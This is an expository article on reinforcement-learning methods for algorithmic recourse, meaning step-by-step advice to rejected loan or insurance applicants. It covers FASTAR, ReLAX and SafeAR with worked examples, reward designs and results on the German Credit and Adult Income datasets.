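# Reinforcement learning for repeated recourse recommendations to rejected applicants

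## Recourse, repeated applications and reinforcement learning

Algorithmic recourse is advice to people rejected by an automated decision system about what to change to be accepted later. Loans are the usual example, but the same question arises in hiring, university admission, bail and medicine. Most research treats the advice as a single calculation, in which a program finds the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. Real applicants take months to make such changes, make them one after another, sometimes fail, and then apply again, often against competitors who have received much the same advice. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for choosing a sequence of actions when each action affects the situation in which the next is taken. Researchers have used it to generate recourse since about 2021. The success rates they report come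 from standard datasets and simulations, not from real applicants who followed the advice and reapplied.

### One applicant, one recommendation

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with a 28-year-old software engineer who applies for a mortgage. The bank's classifier rejects her, and she wants to know why and what she can do to get the loan in future.

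The classifier is the decision model, a function h that takes a list of features x (her income, savings, debts and so on) and returns 1 for acceptance or 0 for refusal. A counterfactual is an altered list x′ that h would accept, for instance her own features with $4,000 more in savings and one fewer debt. It answers her first question by showing a profile that would have got the loan. A recourse recommendation answers the second by listing the changes she should make and, if there are several, perhaps their order.

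The advice can differ from the counterfactual because features affect one another. Taking the advice directly from the counterfactual assumes that the applicant can change each feature independently, whereas a higher salary may also increase her savings and credit score. A proper recommendation therefore needs a causal model of how one change leads to another, and Karimi and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot determine that model. In practice, much of the literature uses counterfactuals instead.

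In its simplest form, the one-shot recourse problem is to find the cheapest x′ that the decision model accepts:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = 1 and x′ being within the applicant's reach.

A recommendation is valid if the decision model accepts the applicant once she has carried it out. For a batch of recommendations, validity is the share that are valid. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, instead count the refused people who would not get the desired prediction by acting on the advice. Validity is easy to check as long as h does not change, since one only has to run the altered profile through it.

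Cost, meaning the effort, time or money that a change takes, is harder to specify because nobody has a table of such figures. Many methods use the distance between x and x′ instead, with each feature rescaled so that differences in dollars do not outweigh differences in years. Distance is a rough substitute, partly because it is usually symmetric, whereas saving $500 is harder than spending it. Rawal and Lakkaraju split cost into the difficulty of changing a given feature at all and the size of the change (raising income by $5,000 is much easier than raising it by $50,000). Because even experts struggle to put a number on the difficulty of changing a feature, Rawal and Lakkaraju propose asking them which of two features is harder to change and fitting numbers to the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model they use, the probability that feature i is the harder one is e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ), where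 βᵢ and βⱼ are the fitted costs. These costs reflect pooled expert opinion and may differ considerably from what the change would cost this particular engineer.

What lies "within reach" depends on the type of feature. Karimi and colleagues distinguish three:

- Actionable features are ones the applicant can change herself, such as her bank balance.
- Indirectly changeable features, which the survey calls "mutable but non-actionable", move only as a consequence of something else. Her credit score rises if she repays her debts regularly, but she cannot simply set it.
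- Immutable features, such as birthplace, never change.

There are also limits on the direction of a change and on what an applicant's circumstances allow. Age can only increase, and a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit at all. Designers write these limits into the search as constraints, but they do not always choose the same ones. Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, list age as an actionable feature that cannot decrease, presumably because a person can always wait.

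Without such constraints, a solver can return a realistic profile that is useless as advice. The survey gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a US visa for a conference. Students with the same academic record and a different birthplace may well get one, so a counterfactual that changes the birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it.

The one-shot problem also assumes, as Karimi and colleagues explain, that the world's dynamics are known and do not change, that the decision model is fixed, and that changes come only from the person seeking recourse. All of these assumptions are harder to defend when people apply repeatedly. If the engineer needs a year to carry out her advice, the bank may have retrained its model by then. Where the number of loans is limited, the threshold (the lowest score that the bank accepts) may have risen because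 other people took the same advice. The formula above also does not specify which change she should make first or what she should do if it goes wrong.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. Here, the agent is the program that issues recommendations, and the applicant is part of the environment.

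At each step the environment is in some state s, for example the engineer's current features. The agent chooses an action a, such as "finish a professional certificate". The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), called the transition function. Transitions can be uncertain because an applicant who looks for a better job may not find one. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In recourse the reward is typically negative for the effort or expense of a step and positive for acceptance. By choosing these numbers, the designer defines what counts as success for the agent.

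The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic and considers only the immediate reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent slightly prefers the shorter route. In another interpretation from the overview, 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. This interpretation suits recourse fairly well because some applicants give up.

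A policy π is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows the policy. The agent learns by using experience to adjust the policy until its value is as high as possible. For recourse, this experience comes from a simulator or from a decision model that the agent can query as often as needed, because learning from real applicants would mean giving thousands of them bad advice.

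A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the applicant got there. Whether this holds depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. If a third refusal discourages people more than a first one, the state must include the number of past refusals.

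An MDP also assumes that the agent sees the full state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent observes only part of it. Repeated recourse is partially observable because, once the engineer has left with her advice, the bank does not know whether she is following it, has got halfway or has given up on the mortgage, and it finds out only if she reapplies. In principle, the agent can handle this by keeping a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, and updating it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Computing the best policy this way is intractable in general, even when all the probabilities are known, so practical systems approximate it.

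### A plan that starts with the dearer step

An example with invented figures shows the benefit of looking ahead. Suppose the bank gives the engineer a score of 50 and accepts applicants who score at least 62. She has three possible steps, which she compares by how many months each takes.

| Step | Cost in months | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the balance on a store card | 1 | +4 |
| Finish a professional certificate | 3 | +2 |
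| Move to a better-paid job | 8 without the certificate, 2 with it | +10 |

No single step takes her to 62. An adviser who always picks the quickest next step will start with the store card, which takes one month and brings her to 54 points. Only the new job can then take her to the threshold in one more step, and it takes eight months, for a total of nine. Starting with the certificate gets her to 62 in five months. The certificate takes three months and earns half as many points as the store card, but it cuts the time needed to get the job to two months. Adding the store card to this plan would only make it a month longer, so the quickest plan leaves it out even if she may take three steps.

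A one-shot solver can make the same mistake. If it counts the months for each feature separately, the certificate and the job take 3 + 8 = 11 months and the card and the job take 1 + 8 = 9 months, so it recommends the card and the job. One could fix this by defining cost(x, x′) as the minimum total cost over all routes from x to x′, but finding that minimum is already a planning problem.

Suppose the reward for each step is minus the number of months it takes, plus 10 if the applicant is accepted, and γ = 0.9. Starting with the card and then changing jobs gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−8 + 10) = 0.8. Starting with the certificate gives −3 + 0.9 × (−2 + 10) = 4.2. An agent with γ = 0 would choose the card because it would only compare the first rewards, −1 and −3.

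For a problem this small there is an exact method, value iteration. It starts from a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

new V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so the values converge. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum.

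In the example, all guesses start at zero. The first sweep gives the starting state a value of −1, because acceptance is more than one step away and the card is the least bad option. The same sweep gives a value of 8 to the state in which she holds the certificate. The second sweep uses that 8 to raise the starting state's value to 4.2, where it stays.

This form of value iteration needs a list of all states and the probability of every transition. Such a list is impractical with twenty features, some of them continuous, so systems built for larger problems train neural networks instead.

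Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between gathering experience with the current policy and passing over that experience several times to improve the policy in small steps. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to change the policy drastically in a single update.

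*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents SAC, an algorithm that trains two networks. An "actor" chooses actions, which can be continuous quantities such as an amount of income, and a "critic" estimates how good those actions are. SAC reuses stored experience, whereas PPO must keep collecting more. Its objective adds to the reward a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so that the agent keeps exploring and does not settle too early on one way of acting.

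The benefit of foresight seems to vary across real datasets. Verma and colleagues compared FASTAR, a planner trained with PPO, with a greedy baseline that took the most rewarding action at each step. On the German Credit dataset, the greedy method found valid recourse for 49.8% of cases and FASTAR for 97.3%. On the Adult Income dataset, the figures were 97.7% and 100%. FASTAR's recourses there changed a single feature on average, which probably left little to plan.

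### Three uses of reinforcement learning

Papers that combine recourse with reinforcement learning do not all give it the same job. (What some researchers call recourse for reinforcement learning agents is a different problem: Hong and Wang (2024), in *Personalized Path Recourse*, edit the path of actions that an agent has itself taken, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concerns explanations of such an agent's behaviour.)

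Some systems use reinforcement learning only to find a single counterfactual. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that takes a profile and outputs a complete counterfactual. For a classifier, the reward is 1 if the decision model returns the desired label and 0 otherwise. They note that this is equivalent to an MDP with a one-step horizon, so there are no future rewards and the discount factor has no effect.

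Reinforcement learning is attractive here because the reward requires only the decision model's output, whereas many rival methods have to differentiate through the model, which rules out models such as random forests. Once trained, the network also produces counterfactuals in batches, without a new search for each person. In one example, the model predicts that a 40-year-old man in sales with a high-school education earns less than $50,000 a year. The network changes his education to a master's degree and his occupation to white-collar work, and leaves his age, race, sex and marital status unchanged. This is informative about what the model responds to, but as advice it amounts to getting a graduate degree and changing careers in one step, with his age still at 40.

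*ReLAX* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) also solves for one counterfactual, though its agent takes several steps. At each step the agent picks a feature it has not yet changed and decides how much to change it, and it stops when the decision model's output flips. Chen and colleagues report counterfactuals that change about 40% fewer features than those of earlier methods and take 42% less time to generate. However, the steps are only part of the search and applicants don't carry them out, so the order in which the agent adjusts income and education doesn't indicate which an applicant should tackle first.

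A second group of systems uses reinforcement learning to plan the steps of one applicant. Each time step is an action she takes, and the transition function is meant to describe her circumstances. This group includes FASTAR and the method in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which models recourse as an MDP whose actions each change one feature, and which allows for people carrying out a step imperfectly. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) also accounts for what each person finds easy or hard, since the right plan depends on it. The quality of the plans depends on the transition function. In the example above, if the transition function had left out that the certificate makes the job easier to get, the agent would have had no reason to recommend the certificate. These planners also leave all other applicants out of the state.

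Reinforcement learning can also supply one policy for a whole applicant pool over many rounds. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, build an agent that does this for settings with a fixed number of places. Each time step is a round of applications, the state covers everyone in the system, and each action recommends a profile to every person refused in that round. The advice affects who reapplies and with what scores, which changes the threshold that the advice was meant to help them clear. The problem is a POMDP because applicants' progress stays hidden until they reapply and some of them leave for good. The reward now measures the outcome for the pool, so a policy that scores well may not give the engineer the plan that takes her the least effort.

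## A policy that plans one applicant's steps: FASTAR

FASTAR is one of the earliest systems to plan an applicant's steps with reinforcement learning, and researchers still compare newer planners with it. Verma and colleagues released it in 2021 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2022. It is a general procedure for turning a recourse problem into an MDP, which standard reinforcement learning software can solve. Verma and colleagues cite an earlier study by Singh and colleagues in which 54 participants each considered 15 scenarios and, overall, preferred step-by-step directions to one-shot advice.

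### States, actions and transitions

The state is the applicant's current list of features, in the form the decision model receives. German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, has 20 features. An action changes one actionable feature, for instance by moving savings up a band.

The transition function first checks the action against the feature's range and rules such as "age cannot decrease". If the action breaks a rule, the profile stays the same and the agent has wasted a step. Otherwise, the function changes the feature and updates whatever depends on it, using a causal model that the designer supplies. In one of the paper's small examples, raising education by one level has a 50% chance of also moving the applicant into the next age group.

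Designers rarely have a full causal model, so FASTAR also accepts simple rules about single features or pairs of features. For German Credit, Verma and colleagues specified only that age and job level cannot decrease and that four features cannot change (loan purpose, personal status, number of dependants and foreign-worker status). For the other two datasets they tested, they added the rule that more education means a higher age. If the designer supplies nothing, the agent may move an applicant from any profile to any other.

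### What each reward term prevents

With the signs written out, the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ is

r = −cost(s, a) − λ · d(s′) + b(s′).

The first term is the cost of the action, which can simply be the size of the change. Without it, the agent would not favor a small change over a large one if both led to acceptance in the same number of steps.

In the second term, d(s′) is the distance from the new profile to the most similar person in the training data, and λ sets its weight. The term discourages routes through profiles that hardly anyone has, such as the highest level of education in the youngest age group. It applies to intermediate profiles as well as the final one, which seems right because the applicant would have to spend some time at each.

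A high λ can keep the agent from learning to make valid recommendations. On German Credit, the share of valid recommendations fell from 97.3% at λ = 0.1 to 40.5% at λ = 10. On Credit Default, a dataset of credit-card customers, it fell from almost 100% to 47.3%, and then to 5.7% at λ = 100. On Adult Income, it stayed at 100%.

The third term, b(s′), is 100 if the decision model accepts the new profile. Otherwise, it is the probability that the model assigns to acceptance. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and would seldom earn the 100 points, so the smaller reward indicates whether it is getting closer to acceptance. Computing this reward requires a decision model that outputs probabilities, not just yes or no.

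An agent could in principle exploit such a reward by staying just below the threshold and collecting it at every step, but it would lose by doing so when acceptance is one step away. Waiting one more step would earn it less than 0.5 points, because the probability is under 0.5 below the threshold, and would reduce the 100 points for acceptance to 99, because γ = 0.99.

### One applicant's episode

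The applicant and her scores are invented, but the feature rules, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and the 100 points come from the German Credit experiment. The cost of an action is the plain distance it covers, with each feature scaled to run from −1 to 1.

A 30-year-old skilled worker asks for a car loan over 36 months. Her savings are in the lowest of five bands. The decision model gives her a 0.31 probability of acceptance and rejects her application. The agent cannot change the loan's purpose or move her to a lower job level.

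The policy's first action moves her savings up one band, a distance of 0.5. Her probability rises to 0.44, and the most similar person in the training data is 0.6 away, so the reward is −0.5 − 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.44 = −0.12. The second action shortens the loan to 24 months. Loans in the data run from 4 to 72 months, so a 12-month change is a distance of 0.35. The model now accepts her, and the most similar person in the training data is 0.7 away, so the reward is −0.35 − 0.07 + 100 = 99.58. The return for the episode is −0.12 + 0.99 × 99.58 = 98.46.

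Suppose the model would also accept her with her present savings if she asked for a 6-month loan, and the agent can change the loan term by any amount in one action. The distance for this one-step plan is 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the two-step plan. But its return is 100 − 0.88 − 0.07 = 99.05, so the agent chooses it, because discounting the extra step lowers the other plan's return by about one point. Her monthly repayments would be six times as large, before interest, but the reward does not account for this.

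### One policy for many applicants

In FASTAR, Verma and colleagues train one policy on profiles from a dataset. The policy can then generate recommendations for any new applicant from the same population with a few passes through a small neural network, whereas most earlier methods run a new search for every person.

FASTAR learns its policy with PPO because there are too many states for exact methods. Even with each numerical feature reduced to four values, German Credit has about 142 billion possible states. Policy iteration, an exact method related to value iteration, took 24 hours with only nine of the 20 features. Training episodes start from real profiles in the data. Starting from random combinations of feature values worked worse, probably because almost every action from an unrealistic profile leads to another unrealistic one and draws a penalty.

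Training FASTAR took about two hours for German Credit and one hour for each of the other datasets, or 15 to 20 minutes with a distributed implementation. Once trained, it takes 0.07 seconds to produce a recommendation on German Credit. MACE, which uses a logic solver, needed at least 38 seconds per applicant, so FASTAR takes less time overall after about 190 applicants, even with two hours of training. DiCE-Random, which samples random changes, needed 0.17 seconds, so FASTAR takes less time overall only after around 72,000 applicants.

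### Results on standard datasets

Verma and colleagues requested recourse for 257 rejected profiles in German Credit, 7,229 in Adult Income and 5,363 in Credit Default. The decision model was a small neural network with an accuracy of about 83%. FASTAR found valid recourse for 99.9% of the profiles in Credit Default, and its results on the other two datasets were similar. The table compares FASTAR with four of the nine baselines on German Credit.

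| Method | Valid (%) | Features changed | Distance to nearest real profile | Constraints respected (%) | Seconds per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.8 | 1.81 | 0.48 | 100 | 4.59 |
| DiCE-Random | 100 | 1.93 | 2.40 | 93.4 | 0.17 |
| DiCE-VAE | 77.8 | 10.12 | 0.97 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| MACE | 100 | 1.99 | 0.60 | 97.1 | 38.45 |
| FASTAR | 97.3 | 1.22 | 0.72 | 100 | 0.07 |

MACE was too slow to run on the neural network, so its row shows results for a logistic regression model. DiCE-VAE is the only other amortised method, and it needs the decision model's gradients.

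FASTAR is the only method in the table that does well on every column, though it does not have the highest validity. It scores perfectly on constraints because its transition function blocks any action that breaks a rule. Most of the other methods did not receive all of the rules, so their constraint scores are a poor measure of how well they search.

FASTAR changes almost exactly one feature on average on both Credit Default and Adult Income. This is more awkward for a system meant to plan sequences, since it leaves little to put in order. However, the count compares only the first and last profiles, so a plan that raises savings four times counts as one change. The greedy method may get stuck in such cases.

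No applicant carried out any of the plans. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* later simulated people who carry out each step imprecisely, and about half of FASTAR's plans on German Credit and Adult Income failed.

### ReLAX, where every change succeeds

ReLAX, the deep reinforcement learning system by Chen and colleagues, has a similar structure, but its transitions are deterministic, so every change happens in full. Its state contains the altered profile and a record of which features the agent has already changed. In *SafeAR*, Wu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) object to this determinism and to FASTAR's practice of minimising only the expected cost when outcomes vary.

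The reward in ReLAX is 1 when the decision flips, minus λ times the increase in distance from the original profile at each step. If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the distances after each step, the increases add up to

(d₁ − 0) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (dₙ − dₙ₋₁) = dₙ.

Without discounting, the return is therefore 1 − λdₙ, which depends on the final profile and not on the route. Chen and colleagues use this identity to show that their agent solves the same problem as a one-shot search. It also means that applicants can't use the order of the agent's steps as a guide. In FASTAR, the route matters because each intermediate profile incurs its own penalty for being unrealistic, and because changing one feature can affect others.

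ReLAX also gives some idea of how much amortisation reduces quality. Chen and colleagues compared a single policy for a whole dataset with a version fine-tuned for each case. On a dataset of sonar signals, the shared policy found valid counterfactuals for 76% of cases and the fine-tuned one for 90%. Fine-tuning took 500 seconds, which is far too long to provide the instant answers that make amortisation attractive.

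Chen and colleagues' case study shows that a recommendation can be close to the original input and still be useless in practice. They trained a model to predict which countries had a high risk of death from COVID-19 and used ReLAX to generate recommendations for 16 high-risk countries. One of the five main recommendations was to decrease the death rate. Chen and colleagues concede that this may sound odd and suggest reading it as advice to improve quality of life more broadly. But a death rate is an outcome that a government cannot simply choose to lower. The distance term does not account for this, so excluding such advice depends on the designer's list of actionable features.

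### Distance as a stand-in for effort

FASTAR's designer can use any cost function, not only distance. Verma and colleagues note that waiting to grow older may be easier than getting a degree and could be given a lower cost, but someone has to supply these figures.

Rescaling the features does not solve this, because people may not be able to act directly on the features the decision model uses. Wu and colleagues give the example of a health insurer whose model uses resting heart rate. A customer can lower it by exercising more, but the difference between two heart rates does not measure how much effort that takes. The state should perhaps include calories burned, even though the insurer's model does not use them.

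*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) tested several methods on simulated users with differing costs. DiCE, which optimises a combination of distance-based measures, did much worse on user satisfaction than methods that minimise expected user cost. This is weaker evidence against distance than it seems, because DiCE also tries to offer diverse options, and the second-best method on the cost measures favoured nearby profiles with few changes. Distance is probably a tolerable proxy for cost for some people but a bad one for others.

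Later researchers have tried to obtain better costs. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* obtains them by asking the applicant. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, checked popular cost functions against minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only after large language models had supplied many more comparisons in place of human judges, so the resulting costs partly reflect language models' estimates of what people find hard.

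Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, infer costs from records of how people's circumstances changed over time. They treat the cost of moving from one profile to another as proportional to −log p, where p is the probability that someone with the first profile moves to the second. A move that half of those people make costs 0.69 units, and one that 1% make costs 4.6. The method needs no expert input, but it assumes that common changes are easy. People often change jobs because they lost the old one, and few people may take a course only because most haven't heard of it. The method has been tested only on synthetic or partly synthetic data, not on real people's histories.

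### A fixed model and no competitors

Like one-shot methods, FASTAR assumes that the decision model stays fixed. A reward that penalises distance makes this assumption riskier because it favours profiles that only just pass. Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025), in *From Search to Sampling*, note that methods that minimise cost often move people only as far as the decision boundary, where the outcome could easily change. They describe an earlier method, ROAR, which looks for recourse that survives the worst change in the model's parameters within a set limit. A bank could retrain FASTAR in a couple of hours whenever it updates its model, but this would not help an applicant who received the old advice six months ago.

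FASTAR's state leaves out all other applicants, so the agent can send a thousand people to the same spot just above the threshold, and each counts as a success even if the lender has money for only a hundred loans. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) addressed this gap by simulating competing applicants, and found that recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. Ceccon and colleagues responded with their pool-wide agent, which gives advice meant to hold for a chosen number of rounds. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) keeps the decision model fixed and, without reinforcement learning, computes the threshold that would result after people respond to the advice.

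### Amortised recourse without reinforcement learning

Several recent methods also train once and then produce recommendations quickly, but they don't use reinforcement learning. Garg and colleagues pair each refused person in the training data with accepted people, choosing nearby ones more often, and train a transformer on the pairs. For a new applicant, the transformer generates an accepted profile one feature at a time. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) trains a generator to produce profiles typical of accepted people and untypical of refused ones. Unlike FASTAR, it requires a differentiable decision model. Both methods still measure closeness by distance or by the number of features changed.

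In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) let each applicant rule out features she cannot change and rank or score the rest by difficulty. Their amortised solver, iCARMA, works within those limits. Ruling features out substantially reduced the share of valid recommendations and made the resulting profiles less plausible. This raises a concern about FASTAR's near-perfect validity, which rests on one list of actionable features for all applicants. Some of the applicants counted as helped may have received advice they could not follow.

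These three methods produce a target profile or a set of changes rather than a plan over time, although Madaan and Bedathur extend theirs to several steps. Planning a sequence therefore does not strictly require reinforcement learning. The stronger reason to use an MDP is that steps can fail. An agent trained with uncertain transitions can account for possible failures when choosing the first step, and the same policy can recommend what to do next if the applicant ends up in an unexpected state.

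## When recommended steps fail: SafeAR and ROSE

FASTAR can plan around steps that might fail, but its training maximises the average return. A plan that usually takes a month but occasionally makes an applicant lose her job can therefore score higher than one that reliably takes two months. The reward also treats every accepted profile alike, so it doesn't favour plans that leave room for small mistakes. Two later systems each address one of these problems. SafeAR, which Wu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2024, penalises plans whose cost varies a lot. ROSE, which Xuan, Sokol and colleagues introduced in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, looks for plans that still work when the applicant carries out each step imprecisely.

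### Three routes to a loan

Wu and colleagues start with an invented applicant whom a company's model has refused a loan. They measure cost in months and compare three policies:

- Policy A is to buy a house. This changes only one feature, but she has a 30% chance of managing it in any given month and otherwise stays where she was.
- Policy B is to change jobs. This gets her the loan 90% of the time, but 10% of the time she loses her current job and ends up unemployed. The expected cost is 1.5 months.
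- Policy C is to study part-time and then build up savings. A failure at either step leaves her no worse off, and the expected cost is 2.2 months.

Under policy A, one month always passes and she then has a 70% chance of having to start again. Her expected cost m is therefore 1 + 0.7m, which gives m = 1/0.3, or about 3.3 months. A method that minimises the number of changed features would choose A, even though it is the slowest on average, while one that minimises expected cost would choose B. Some applicants would presumably prefer C, which gets them the loan within three months 98% of the time. Distance-based methods could miss C because more education may count as a bigger change than a better-paid job.

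To describe such differences, Wu and colleagues borrow two measures from finance. Value at Risk, VaR, is the cost that the applicant will not exceed with a chosen probability α:

VaR_α = the smallest c for which P(cost ≤ c) ≥ α.

Conditional Value at Risk, CVaR, is the average cost in the cases that do exceed it:

CVaR_α = E[cost | cost > VaR_α].

Under policy A, the chance of owning a house within n months is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is 94% after eight months and 96% after nine, so VaR₉₅ is nine months. An applicant who is still trying after nine months needs another 3.3 months on average, so CVaR₉₅ is 12.3 months.

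Policy B shows why VaR alone isn't enough. Suppose the job change itself takes one month. For the expected cost to be 1.5 months, recovering from unemployment must take five more months on average. VaR₉₀ is only one month because the 10% of cases in which she loses her job lie just beyond the cut-off, so the policy looks excellent. CVaR₉₀, which averages over those cases, is six months.

### Penalising spread one step at a time

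SafeAR scores a policy by the mean of its total reward minus β times the standard deviation, where costs are negative rewards and β is a risk weight. At β = 0 only the average matters. The algorithm, greedy risk-sensitive value iteration, allows a fixed number of steps H and works backwards from the last one:

V_h(s) = maxₐ [ μ(r + V_{h+1}(s′)) − β σ(r + V_{h+1}(s′)) ].

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the states s′ that action a may lead to. Every state has a value of zero after step H, and an accepted applicant incurs no further cost. With β = 0, this is ordinary value iteration without discounting.

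Wu and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A customer who smokes, drinks and has high cholesterol and a high body mass index wants a lower health insurance premium. Every step takes three months and has a cost of 1. Quitting drinking alone would be enough, but each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Quitting smoking and then moving to the Midwest takes two steps, each with a 90% chance of success. Changing her diet and exercising takes three steps that always succeed.

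For the first route, let c be the cost including the penalty. An attempt costs 1, and half the time she faces c again. The mean and standard deviation of that remaining cost are both c/2, so c = 1 + c/2 + βc/2, which gives c = 2/(1 − β). The same reasoning gives 2/(0.9 − 0.3β) for the second route. The table assumes she can keep trying indefinitely.

| Route | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Recursion, β = 0 | Recursion, β = 0.5 | Recursion, β = 1 | Whole-route score, β = 1 |
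|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit drinking | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.00 | no finite value | 3.41 |
| Quit smoking, then move | 2.22 | 0.50 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.72 |
| Diet and exercise | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The recursion selects quitting drinking at β = 0, quitting smoking and moving at β = 0.5, and diet and exercise at β = 1. These choices match the costs Wu and colleagues report for their three policies.

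### Why the recursion can miss the best policy

The choice at β = 1 is wrong by SafeAR's own objective. The last column applies the mean and standard deviation to the whole route, as the objective requires, and the second route is better, at 2.72 against 3.00. The recursion penalises this route too much because it applies a separate penalty to the spread of each step. The variances of independent steps add up, so two steps with a standard deviation of 0.35 each have a combined standard deviation of 0.50, not 0.70. Values from later steps also already include penalties, so the recursion counts some of the spread more than once.

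At high risk weights, the recursion can treat a step that often succeeds as no better than one that never does. With β = 1, the equation for quitting drinking becomes c = 1 + c, the same as for a step that never succeeds. More generally, if failure leaves the applicant where she was, this happens to any step with success probability p once β reaches √(p/(1 − p)). At β = 2, that includes every step with a success rate of 80% or less.

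Wu and colleagues' results fit this. In a sample of 2,000 people from Adult Income, the share who reached the desired outcome within 12 steps fell from 99.5% at β = 0 to 71.7% at β = 2. They attribute this to the penalty for variation outweighing the mean cost. The recursion probably contributes too, because it gives accepted and refused applicants the same final value of zero, so a policy is not penalized for never getting someone accepted. On a dataset of health insurance charges, raising β from 0 to 1 increased the mean cost from 1.74 to 2.79 and VaR₉₅ from 3.42 to 4.42, while the variance fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

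Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee an optimal policy. A better recursion over the same states would not fully solve this problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the second the decision maker can choose a reward of 0 or 1. Someone who remembers the first reward can choose the second so that the total is always 1, with no variance, but this is impossible for someone who knows only the current state. Similarly, the best advice for an applicant may depend on how much time and money she has already spent, but SafeAR's policy depends only on her features and the step number.

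Taking past costs into account creates other problems. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that a decision maker who has been unexpectedly lucky may deliberately incur losses to keep the variance small. For recourse, this would mean advising someone who found a job quickly to waste a few months. They also prove that the optimization problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof applies even to the question of whether any policy has zero variance, so the problem remains NP-hard when variance is replaced with standard deviation, as in SafeAR.

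Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, add the accumulated reward to the state and alternate between improving the policy and updating a guess at its mean. Their algorithm reaches a local optimum, and the global one under an extra condition. Another option is to change the objective to an exponential utility function, which, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis note, penalises risk and still allows an exact backward recursion on the original states. Wu and colleagues tried a smaller change, penalising only worse-than-average outcomes, and got similar results. This penalty seems closer to what applicants mean by risk.

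### Results on Adult Income and German Credit

The backward sweep visits every state, so Wu and colleagues grouped ages, working hours and other numbers into a few bands. This left 57,600 states for Adult Income and 147,456 for a nine-feature version of German Credit. Computing a policy for all of them took 23 and 60 seconds respectively. They also describe a version for a single applicant, which updates only the states that applicant reaches in simulated attempts.

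They simulated 100 attempts to follow the policy, each limited to 12 steps, for each of 25,923 low-income profiles in Adult Income and 281 refused profiles in German Credit. The decision models were random forests.

| Dataset and risk weight | Mean cost | Variance | VaR₉₅ | CVaR₉₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, β = 0 | 3.49 | 1.23 | 4.76 | 7.53 |
| Adult Income, β = 0.5 | 3.59 | 0.77 | 4.44 | 7.40 |
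| German Credit, β = 0 | 1.65 | 0.48 | 2.63 | 4.56 |
| German Credit, β = 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 2.48 | 4.40 |

On Adult Income, the variance fell by 37% while mean cost rose by only 3%. But CVaR₉₅ fell by less than 2%, so the worst cases stayed nearly as bad. The safer policies also changed slightly more features and moved people further from their original profiles, which supports Wu and colleagues' argument that a short distance does not imply a low risk.

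The differences can be larger for individuals than for these averages. For one profile in German Credit, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced VaR₉₅ from 7 to 5 while the mean cost rose from 2.48 to 2.81. Raising β to 0.75, the most cautious setting, reduced the variance again but increased VaR₉₅ to 5.4 and the mean cost to 3.87.

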